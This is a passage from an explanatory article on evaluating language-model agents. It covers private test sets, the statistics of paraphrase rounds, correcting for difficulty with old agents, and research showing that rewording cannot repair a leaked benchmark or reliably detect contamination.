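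Li and colleagues withheld two styles from training. The trained model lost no points on conversational sentences and 6.8 points on sentences with typos, down from 28.8 before training. The remaining loss may be due to chance, given how many styles they tested. The results on these two styles don't show whether the training would help with object synonyms.

A private set also becomes less reliable with use. A developer who submits twenty versions of an agent and keeps the best one has partly fitted it to the private sentences without reading them, so evaluators should limit the number of submissions. Running the test on a company's hosted model sends the sentences to that company. If the evaluator announces which kind was withheld, developers can train on it before the next round.

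Writing new paraphrases for each round avoids most of this but makes scores harder to compare between rounds, because one round's paraphrases may be easier than another's. If each round spreads its tasks evenly over *V* wordings, and the effects of wordings have standard deviation σₜ, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of √(2σₜ²/*V*) from wording alone. With σₜ = 5 points, this is 3.2 points for five wordings and 1.0 for fifty. With five wordings per round, a three-point improvement could easily come from the choice of wordings.

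When new paraphrases replace old ones, the evaluator can correct for a change in difficulty by running an old agent on the new set. Suppose last year's best agent scored 70% on the old paraphrases and this year's scores 74% on the new ones. If the old agent scores 78% on the new set, the new paraphrases are easier and the new agent is worse than the old one. The old agent has to be exactly the same model, which is easiest to guarantee with open weights. Rerunning several old agents is better, because the score of an agent that copes with almost any wording may barely change even if the new set is harder for agents that are more sensitive to wording.

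### Why rewording does not repair a leaked benchmark

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested under controlled conditions whether new wording can make a leaked benchmark valid again, as some benchmark designers hope. They chose ten language models that had passed three checks for prior exposure to five benchmarks, then deliberately trained the models on those benchmarks. Some training runs mixed the test questions with 20,000 other examples, while others used only the questions, repeated three times. The researchers then changed the questions in twenty ways, including synonyms, restructured sentences, typos, translation and new questions based on the old ones.

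They judged each method by two measures:

- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update.
- *Resistance* is the share of updated questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the leaked originals.

Comparing overall accuracy can miss changes in the results on individual questions. Suppose a clean model answers only questions 1 and 2 of five correctly in both wordings, so fidelity is 100%. After the leak, it answers only questions 4 and 5 of the reworded set correctly. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but four of the five results have changed, so resistance is 20%.

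None of the twenty methods had significantly higher resistance on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none achieved both strong fidelity and strong resistance. However, fidelity is an imperfect measure, because if the clean model is sensitive to wording, even a perfect paraphrase will change some of its results and lower the score.

The same problem affects methods that leave the questions unchanged but try to suppress memorised answers while the model is responding. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) argues that a matching overall score doesn't show that such a method has restored the model's real ability. Instead, it compares the probability of solving each question, and groups questions that are similarly difficult for the clean model.

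Rewording is also an unreliable way to detect a leak. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered a paraphrase correctly after failing the original question, which memorising the original can't explain. So some drops in score that look like signs of a leak may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. A small drop, such as the 2% that Cohen-Inger and colleagues found on MMLU, doesn't show that little leaked either, because a model may recognise the reworded question.

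Removing the exact questions from the training data doesn't solve this either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that reworded questions, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain and lead the model to the answer.

An agent that has memorised a solution, such as where the book is in an ALFWorld room, can still use that solution with any paraphrase it understands. Rewording prevents this only if the agent needs the original wording to recall the solution, and training on paraphrases can remove that need. The agent would then score the same on the original and paraphrased instructions, and only moving the book would reveal the memorisation.
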